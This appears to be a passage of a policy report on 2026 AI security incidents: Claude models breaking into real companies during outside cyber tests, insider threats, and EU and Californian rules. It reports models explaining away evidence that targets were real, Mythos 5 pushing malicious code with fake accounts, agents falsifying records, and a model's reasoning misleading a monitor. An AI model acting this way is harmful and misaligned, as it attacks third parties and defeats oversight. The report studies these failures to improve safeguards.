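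They studied the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's investigation process and its planned remedies. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Their work is good independent evidence of what the agents did and why, but it can't confirm who at OpenAI knew about the warnings or whether the new escalation rules are adequate. Accounts of those matters rely on OpenAI's own statements and on what employees have told reporters.

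Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety and alignment teams, two of whom had helped investigate the break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood. He says he was told he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute. The three warned that their dismissal was already having a chilling effect on former colleagues. Such an effect would matter for escalation even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because the new system relies partly on employees to report what the monitors miss.

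OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early warnings. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and others have asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Sabin. State officials can demand to know which team saw the agents on the internet in May and whom it told, and they may get answers before the review ends.

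## Claude's break-ins during outside tests: an operational, security or alignment failure

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. Staff reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents, covering six runs, in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Each time, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, in a test environment belonging to the contractor Irregular. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

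The intrusion with the most serious effects reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything. Anthropic changed its explanation of these events twice in six weeks, and each new explanation meant that someone different had something to fix.

### Three explanations in six weeks

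On 30 July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its task and tools.) It reasoned that Claude had been told it had no internet access, so it could arguably assume that any system it found was part of the exercise. Accordingly, Anthropic promised to secure its evaluation pipeline, monitor more transcripts, improve its investigation tools and check its contractors more rigorously. It mentioned training only briefly, saying that one of the models needed it.

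By 31 August, Anthropic had published a post describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The alignment problems were motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also wrote that its internal security "was not a contributing factor", because the open connection was in someone else's environment and the models did not have to hack their way out of anything.

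That is true in the sense that no model defeated Anthropic's own defences. But the company admitted that its spring security drive had overlooked evaluations, and the two statements are consistent only if "internal security" excludes tests at a contractor. That definition favours Anthropic, which had commissioned the tests and supplied the models.

The biggest change came on 9 September in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. The July search had missed those transcripts. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as severe.

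If the July explanation is right and Claude attacked real systems because it thought they were fake, then showing it that they were real should have stopped it. To test this, Anthropic's researchers restarted the Claude Mythos 5 run at chosen points and edited the evidence in front of the model. At one point, signs of a real system raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only a blunt statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

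The researchers also showed each piece of evidence from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model clearly stated that the systems were real for only 1% of its actions.

These experiments greatly weaken the case that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake, though they don't establish that it knew the truth and ignored it. A rerun that starts midway includes everything the model has already done, which may influence it to continue the same way. Anthropic calls its attempts to read the model's internal state inconclusive on their own, and says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

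### What each model did when the target looked real

| Model | During the incident | What the reruns added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued | More signs of reality made no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut action against the target from about 69% of reruns to 23% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered that the internet might be real, then argued its way back to a simulation | A reminder of the permitted targets stopped it 90% of the time when it came last, and 40% when it came three turns earlier |
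| Internal research model | Decided that the internet was a replica, later recognised a real company and stopped | Stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point |

In July Anthropic said that the newest of the three, the research model, was the only one to stop once it recognised a real target. It said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The warning was well judged, because the reruns suggest that the research model may have stopped by luck. The models also had different tasks and saw different evidence, so readers can't use the table to rank them.

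In a simulated version of the test, which allows a fairer comparison, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. But the older Opus 4.6 did so in only 21%, so Mythos 5 looks more like an unusually bad model than part of a steady improvement. Anthropic adds that a model would be right to conclude that such a test is fake, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

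Some of the recklessness also had a technical cause. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the command for ending the task from working. The model tried to end the task seven more times, and during the run it broke into a third party's machine. The research model had also lost its target, which the environment had shut down on a timer. When researchers reran that case with a way to quit without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of discovering the loss. Even if an alignment team trains a model to abandon hopeless tasks, an engineer still has to make sure that the model can exit.

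### The same model with internet access allowed

A separate incident that July helps distinguish between the explanations. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately turned on internet access for its own cybersecurity tests, so a connection left open by mistake could not be the cause. Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, AISI (2026) reports. No real harm followed.

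AISI's researchers then studied the model's behaviour in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for treating those people as simulated. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent faults.

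This is good support for the alignment explanation from outside Anthropic, though AISI was investigating an incident in its own environment and had some interest in sharing the blame. Even so, AISI writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice that they are in a test. If the models are noticing the tests, the case for changes to training is weaker than it looks.

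No outside review of the Irregular incidents appears to have come out by early December. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially of eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR's October paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate from that investigation. It was based solely on Anthropic's internal August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

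### A remedy and an owner for each explanation

Anthropic has published a long list of repairs but rarely says which team is responsible for them, so the last column below is inferred from who controlled each part of the tests.

| What went wrong | Remedy | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|
| The environment was open to the internet | No access by default, a check before every evaluation, and supervised attempts to escape | Irregular, with Anthropic's security engineers checking |
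| Nobody was watching the runs live | Software that blocks a suspicious action, ends the run and alerts a person | Irregular in its own environment, Anthropic's monitoring staff elsewhere |
| The instructions were false about the internet and set no limits | A list of permitted targets and actions | Anthropic's evaluation staff, who supplied the prompt |
| Some tasks became impossible | Proof that each task has a solution, and a working way to give up | Irregular for the task, Anthropic for the harness |
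| The models explained away evidence and risked harm | Training that rewards stopping, and new tests before release | Anthropic's alignment and reinforcement-learning teams |

Rewriting the instructions is the easiest of these fixes. The statement "You do not have internet access" was false in these tests, and it gave Claude a reason to dismiss every real website as fake. Anthropic now tells evaluators to write "You should not access the internet", which still applies if somebody has left a connection open.

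Repairing its training led Anthropic to re-examine an earlier product decision. While developing Mythos 5, it trained one version in several environments designed to teach it to respect boundaries, and another without them. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between runs, but employees found it much more usable. Weak evidence also suggested that the extra environments made the model lazy. Anthropic released the second version and now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of Mythos 5 with more of this training had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, compared with 4 for the released model (lower is better). Anthropic has found no single root cause, but leaving out the environments was probably part of it. There would have been little reason to revisit that decision if the company had kept its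 July explanation.

The monitoring staff can't leave biased reasoning to another team either. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. Without the written reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The new live monitors reliably caught all the behaviour that Anthropic tested, but Anthropic, like OpenAI, used incidents it already knew about.

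### Why the tests escaped attention

Safety staff commissioned the evaluations and Irregular hosted them, while Anthropic's security team focused on the company's own systems. The arrangement looked safe by the usual standards of weight security because the tests ran on separate infrastructure, where a model that got out could not reach Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. The classifiers against hacking were off, as in OpenAI's test. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that it was wrong.

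Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations. It reports that the unwanted attacks occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns in. They were also hard to spot, because ordinary security software flags nearly everything in a hacking test.

This explains why nobody noticed an attack on the wrong target. It is a weaker excuse for missing the open connection, which somebody could have found without reading any transcripts. If an environment should have no internet access, any outside traffic is a sign of trouble, whatever the model is doing. AISI caught its own incident because security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. It contained the activity within about an hour of detection, although the test had been running for three days.

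Irregular and Anthropic also describe the extent of the fault differently. Irregular traces it to a single evaluation scenario, in which its staff had chosen a fictional company name that matched a real domain. Anthropic says its three July incidents each involved a different scenario. If Irregular is right, switching off one test deals with most of the problem, but if Anthropic is right, every test in the same environment needs checking and the shared internet access is the more serious fault.

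Other developers had similar incidents. Irregular told OpenAI about one on 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular of its findings. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models had also been told they had no internet access, and that one broke into a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports that Meta also disclosed a case, which an Irregular spokesperson attributed to the same issue.

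The test environment is the most obvious explanation, since models from three developers got into trouble in the same contractor's environment. But Irregular also says that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. The open connection therefore made the break-ins possible but not inevitable, and an alignment failure remains a possible explanation. Irregular plays that explanation down, writing that its incident reveals nothing particularly notable about the behaviour of any specific model. It also still says that the models believed they were in a simulation, a claim that Anthropic withdrew.

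### Responsibility for outside evaluators

*Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who asked, "Who is ultimately responsible?" He was also concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. The AI Incident Database (2026), which catalogues harm involving AI, lists both Irregular and Anthropic as deployers of the system in one of the three incidents. Anthropic said in July that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a decent way to treat a contractor, but it leaves open what anyone at Anthropic should do.

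Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. Every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to practices that include most of the environment, monitoring and instruction fixes in the table. Evaluators do most of this work. They check the sandbox, confirm that each task can be solved, watch the run and end it if the model leaves its permitted scope. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally, but it doesn't say which of its teams checks that the evaluators comply, or what happens if they don't.

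In August, OpenAI announced a review of its outside testing. The review was to cover how the company identifies high-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope, handles requests for internet access, and sets the conditions for stopping a run. An AI company and its outside tester should settle these matters before a test begins, and Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other on one of them.

A developer that sets rules for its evaluators also gains some control over people who are supposed to judge it independently. Rules about sealing a sandbox barely reduce an evaluator's independence, but limits on internet access can affect the result. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes essential, because real attackers use the internet and testing without it may understate the danger. Under its rules, Anthropic works with an evaluator that requests internet access to determine whether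 they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. This condition is sensible, but it gives Anthropic some influence over how hard the test of its own model will be.

The developer also needs someone with authority to stop a contractor's test. Anthropic clearly had that authority, since it halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its staff found the first suspicious transcripts. That was six months after the earliest incident now known.

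## Insider threats: employees and AI agents with legitimate access

A contractor such as Irregular gets only part of the access that a developer's own employees have. Most security measures keep out unauthorized people, so they do little to stop an engineer from stealing files his job requires him to open. Linwei Ding did this at Google for almost a year before anyone noticed. Because his case went to trial, much more is known about it than about most insider thefts.

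### How Linwei Ding took Google's designs

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software for the graphics chips in its data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

The files described the chips, machines and software Google uses to train large models, including its own Tensor Processing Units and the program that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. They were not model weights. At the trial, prosecutors put the total at more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

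Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023, Ding had also founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, to build software for coordinating AI chips. That November he circulated a company document that described the plan as replicating and upgrading Google's platform.

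Google had several controls that might have caught him.

| Control at Google | What happened |
|---|---|
| Software that monitors and logs certain file transfers | The PDFs escaped immediate detection, but the uploads stayed in the logs |
| Access to sensitive files only for staff whose jobs need them | Ding's job needed them |
| A contract that forbids competing work | He disclosed neither company |
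| Badge records compared with the places from which employees log in | A colleague scanned his badge on three days in December 2023, while he was in China |
| Limits on network access from China | Google detected an upload he made from there on 2 December 2023, though prosecutors do not say how |

On 8 December, Google's investigator questioned Ding about that last upload. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He also signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all his copies. Google left his network access in place, and he resigned on 26 December.

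Google suspended Ding's access and searched his earlier network activity only after learning, around 29 December, that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing the month before. The search found a year of uploads. Footage from the building's entrance showed the colleague scanning Ding's badge. Ding had already booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and the FBI searched his home on 6 January.

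The three-week delay mattered because an investigator who searched the old logs on 8 December could have cut off Ding's access before he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. According to the US Department of Justice, he downloaded them less than two weeks before he resigned, so after he had signed the statement.

Google had therefore held a record of the first upload for 19 months. It looked for that record because of Ding's conduct at an investor conference, which no monitoring software on Google's network would have detected.

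### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that he never used, shared or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the state. The evidence suggested only that Ding came to want, in the judge's words, "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic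 espionage by US judge*, 2026).

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding was also fined $2,500 according to Miller, or $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). He is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

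The ruling is a useful warning to security teams that look mainly for foreign agents. The judge saw Ding as an engineer who wanted to run a start-up, a motive that many other Google engineers might share.

### A recorder in a conference room

In a more recent case, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*. On 9 October the authorities arrested an engineer, who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, for allegedly planting it. He has made a first appearance in federal court and is presumed innocent unless convicted. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee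 arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

According to the complaint, cameras showed the engineer near the room on several dates, and he had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where the company's leaders sat. A chatbot account linked to a family member had allegedly received questions about building a continuous recorder and encrypting a memory card. On 5 October, security staff allegedly found a second recorder in his unattended bag.

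If the allegations are true, he could have collected research plans and details of government work without accessing a server. Anthropic's 2024 plan to have its offices swept for listening devices seems more reasonable in light of that risk.

### Who sees the signs, and who needs the access

Security staff see log-ins and file transfers. Personnel and legal staff are more likely to hear about second jobs, grievances and resignations. At Google, the security logs showed the uploads, Ding sent his resignation to his manager, investors in Beijing knew about his company, and the colleague who had his badge knew he was away. Each fact could have had an innocent explanation, and Google didn't put them together until late December.

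Giving fewer people access would help, but it is hard to restrict safety researchers' access. Someone who studies whether a model hides its aims may need to examine its internal workings, alter its training or run it without safeguards. Anthropic, for example, deliberately trained a model on 80 practice environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. The experiment provided useful evidence about how misalignment arises, but it required people who could train a highly capable model and left them in charge of one that behaved worse than any model on sale. The experts who told RAND that only a few dozen people should have access to weights would have to decide how many such researchers to include.

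Safety researchers also talk to colleagues outside the company, and what they regard as peer review may look like a leak to a security team. A disputed example is OpenAI's April 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team.

Aschenbrenner gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security badly inadequate against theft by foreign states. After a serious security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members, and HR gave him a formal warning. OpenAI later fired him for leaking. He said the alleged leak was a document of safety ideas that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. Such sharing, he said, was normal at the company. He also said OpenAI had told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again.

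OpenAI told The New York Times the following month that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with much of what he had since said about its work, including its security.

Both sides agree that OpenAI accused him of leaking, but they disagree about whether he would have kept his job if he had never written the memo. Outsiders cannot settle that without seeing the document and OpenAI's records. The 2026 dispute over Tomek Korbak's communications with METR is similar.

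Both disputes matter for catching another insider like Ding, because insider-threat programmes depend on employees reporting colleagues' odd behaviour. Employees will report less if they think that criticising security may get them classed as a security problem. It would help if someone other than the managers being criticised decided whether a disclosure was a leak.

### What the frameworks promise

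The security chapter of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a row for "Insider threats". In that row, OpenAI promises to screen and train employees and contractors, monitor for unusual activity, and run models in sandboxes with outgoing connections restricted by default. OpenAI thus treats a model as a kind of insider, at least when listing controls.

The chapter on safety covers much the same danger under "loss of control", a category that includes acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. The second of its three tiers describes a model that can evade monitoring and, for example, slip hidden vulnerabilities past expert reviewers. The same description would fit a very capable, disloyal engineer. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. The head of safety systems, the head of preparedness and the chief information security officer are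 among those who may propose changes to the framework, and the legal department oversees the process. None of them is explicitly responsible for the overlap between the two chapters.

| Developer | Measures for people | Measures for models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Screening, training, monitoring for unusual activity | Sandboxes, restricted outgoing connections |
| Anthropic | Less standing access to weights; planned central logs of critical AI development | The same logs; sandboxes or classifiers for the most autonomous agents; automated review of changes to infrastructure code |
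| Google DeepMind | Background checks, insider-risk teams | Monitoring of written reasoning; access controls that also hinder thieves |

Outsiders can hardly test lists like these. Anthropic's third-level security standard was easier to judge in 2025 because it specified which attackers the company had to withstand. But in May of that year, about a week before activating the standard for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from those attackers.

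At the time, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that the term covered any employee with access to systems that process model weights. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many people that was. He also criticised the company for lowering the requirement just before having to meet it. Anthropic considered the change minor, partly because it thought jailbreaks were a more likely danger than theft.

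The Ding case supports Greenblatt's objection. Ding had authorised access to what he stole, so a similar definition would have excluded him from the threats Google's standard covered too, and his method of pasting text into Apple Notes was unsophisticated. In Anthropic's defence, a leading model's weights are far larger than 2,000 pages of notes, so limits on outgoing data give a security team a better chance of stopping someone who tries to copy the weights.

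The present policy instead recommends that the whole industry meet SL4, which includes protection against insiders, for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic's firmer plan for itself is to keep central logs that AI systems would search. That plan addresses the weakness Ding exploited, since Google had the records but no reason to read them. Its success will depend on who follows up on what the software finds.

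### The agent as an insider

In spring 2026, Anthropic reduced standing access for "human and automated accounts". A single measure could cover both because an agent's access is much like an employee's. The agent has credentials, works inside the network and may keep permissions it no longer needs. Temporary access, complete logs and a second approval for risky changes are sensible precautions for both. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored secrets, as a dishonest employee with the same access could have done.

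Monitoring employees and monitoring AI agents have the same weak point, the person who receives the warning. Google's investigator had a real alert about Ding but got a false explanation. Anthropic found that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer.

The comparison between employees and AI agents starts to fail when it comes to motive. People who investigate insiders look for debts, grudges, job offers and sudden travel. Ding, for example, had two companies and a one-way ticket. An agent has no personal life to check for such signs, and it may do harm just by trying too hard to finish an assigned task. Screening a model therefore means testing its behaviour, though the model may recognise that it is being tested.

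The developer has some advantages over an ordinary employer. It can read the reasoning an agent writes out, look through its training, and rerun an incident many times with the evidence changed, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. Nobody could rerun Ding's decision in May 2022 to see whether a better salary would have changed it. An employer can also record everything an agent does, whereas recording everything an employee does would be oppressive and, in many places, illegal.

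Requiring two approvals for each change protects a company less when the reviewers are copies of one AI model than when they are employees. Suppose 1 employee in 100 would approve a harmful change. If two reviewers are independent, the chance that both would approve it is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model has a flaw that makes it approve the change. A second copy has the same weights and very probably the same flaw, so requiring its approval too leaves the risk close to 1 in 100. A person or a different model would be a better second reviewer, though models with similar training may share some faults.

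Copies of an AI agent can also work together on a scale that people rarely manage. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, while Ding had to persuade one colleague to scan his badge.

The law does little to help a company control an agent. Ding's sentence was short, but prison, a criminal record and the loss of a career still deter most employees. An agent cannot go to prison, and its signature on a statement like Ding's would be worthless. A developer can shut down or retrain a model but has little reason to rely on that prospect as a deterrent, and punishing a model for bad behaviour that monitors catch may teach it to hide the behaviour. Companies therefore need technical limits to provide the restraint that contracts and criminal law partly provide for employees.

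The two kinds of insider can also act together. If Ding had asked a coding agent to summarise Google's chip designs and save the summaries, the logs might have recorded an approved tool doing routine work. An investigator would then need to find out who instructed the agent as well as which account moved the file. Anthropic is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, but an employee who does so deliberately will look for a way round them. Outsiders can also manipulate an agent with a single prompt injection message, whereas a spy might spend months cultivating an engineer.

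### Security staff or alignment staff?

Security staff have the better claim to responsibility for insider threats day to day. They issue the credentials, keep the logs and can cut off access within minutes. They can do this without knowing why an agent misbehaved, which may take months to explain. Anthropic took about six weeks to revise its account of the break-ins during outside tests.

The argument for alignment staff is that a security repair doesn't change the model. OpenAI's repair in July had this problem, and security engineers lack the training and tools to find out what a model has learned.

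Alignment staff would be a poor choice as sole owners, however. They need models to run with fewer restrictions for their own experiments, and some of them helped train the model under suspicion, a conflict of interest that companies normally avoid when investigating employees.

When an employee is under suspicion, security staff usually suspend the person's access, while personnel and legal staff investigate and help decide whether the person may return. When the suspect is an AI agent, alignment staff could do the investigating and help decide whether it may return. Security staff would have the right to stop the agent immediately, and would restore its access only after alignment staff had explained its behaviour or agreed on narrower permissions. Whoever wanted the agent back at work would then have to justify its return.

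This would be disruptive to apply. When a company suspends an engineer, it loses one person's work, but a fault in a model is a reason to suspend every agent that runs on it. At a developer where agents write much of the code, that could stop most projects for days. A security engineer on call at night is unlikely to order that without a written rule and a senior executive's backing.

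## European and Californian rules on who answers for safety and security

Companies mostly decide for themselves who may stop a test or hold back a release. The European Union and California now require the largest developers to explain how they manage severe risks, and the European rules also cover who inside the company should be responsible.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Because the Act states the duties in general terms, independent experts drafted a code of practice that sets out one way to meet them. The code is voluntary, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*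 (2025).

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's chapter on safety and security, along with a statement by its drafters. The chapter has ten commitments. A signatory writes a framework, assesses each model's risks, and proceeds only if it judges them acceptable. It also sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these providers, and explains how it decided to proceed. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

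Commitment 8 requires signatories to define four responsibilities and divide them among the board, the executives, the operational teams and any internal or external auditors. Under the code, a company that follows a model arrangement counts as having done this properly.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or an independent council |
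| Ownership | Managing the risks, and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, with operational managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the owners, including through risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board or council whether all this is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

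Banks divide risk in much the same way. The head of research owns the risk because he or she can change the model, and the monitor is not responsible for launching it. This division is also a sensible answer to the dispute over OpenAI's merger of safety and research, since research manages the risk and an executive from outside research checks the work. A company may divide responsibility differently, but it then has to persuade the AI Office that its arrangement is clear enough.

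The people with these responsibilities must also have appropriate staff, money, computing power, and "access to information and knowledge". Such access matters because people handling safety problems have sometimes lacked it. X's safety staff struggled to find the right team at xAI, and the leaders handling OpenAI's incident of 5 July did not know about the agents' message board.

The code rarely puts a number on "appropriate". One exception is evaluation time, for which it gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods. That includes designing the tests and analysing the results, but it is still far longer than the 48 to 72 hours that Irregular says it typically has to run its simulations.

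Signatories also promise a healthy "risk culture". Signs of this include staff who feel comfortable raising concerns and a company that does not retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. The example about retaliation would not clearly protect someone in Tomek Korbak's position, because METR, the organisation he says he was dismissed over, is not a public authority.

### Thieves and insiders

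Each signatory sets a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must include insiders and "non-state external threats", which the code describes as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with no existing access to the company. These are close to the attackers RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. The code does not name states, but a company must add any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do.

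The code defines insider threats as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources, as well as accidental leaks. A dishonest research manager and a model that copies its own weights therefore count as the same kind of threat, and one Security Goal must cover both. A signatory would have trouble repeating Anthropic's May 2025 decision to exclude sophisticated insiders.

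The chapter lists background checks, training in how to recognise and report insider threats, sandboxes around models, and checks of training data for tampering as measures against insiders. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same aims. Most of the chapter's detailed security measures protect model weights, so they would have done little to stop Linwei Ding, who took designs for chips and software.

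### California's act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of the following:

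- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition thus covers both misuse and misalignment. The framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", including from insiders.

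The Californian act requires much less than the European code on who is responsible for safety and security. A developer has to describe its approach to "internal governance practices" that ensure it carries out its processes, but it does not have to name a responsible executive, keep anyone independent of research, or give anyone a budget. An analysis for a California Assembly committee noted that an earlier version of the bill set no particular standards for safety plans and only required companies to explain them.

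The act is stronger on models that a company uses internally. The framework must cover risks from such use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Late amendments made these summaries confidential, according to a later California Assembly analysis.

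The act also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report dangers to the attorney general, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response. The late amendments removed contractors from this protection, so it would not cover someone at an outside tester such as Irregular.

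### Which incidents a company must report

| Event | European code | California's act |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if it meets the definition of a critical safety incident |
| Theft of weights that injures nobody | 5 days | No report, unless it leads to a catastrophe |
| A model's serious cyberattack on another company | 5 days | 15 days, only if the harm is catastrophic or control is lost and someone is hurt |
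| One person's death | 10 days | 15 days, if loss of control or access to stolen weights caused it |
| Serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days for bodily injury, on the same conditions |
| A model's deception of its developer to get round controls | No separate deadline | 15 days, if it materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test for deception |

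California shortens its deadline to 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved, and they also apply when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the model caused the harm. The company must then send updates every four weeks until the case is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that.

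California said the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody was hurt, and the agents' falsified records would have counted only if they had shown materially increased catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said it was a mistake to choose this law over his broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The late amendments to SB 53 had also narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

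The break-in appears to fall under the European code's five-day reporting deadline. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from an OpenAI blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). OpenAI published that post a day after identifying its agents' connection to the attack, so the complaint alone does not show that the company missed the deadline.

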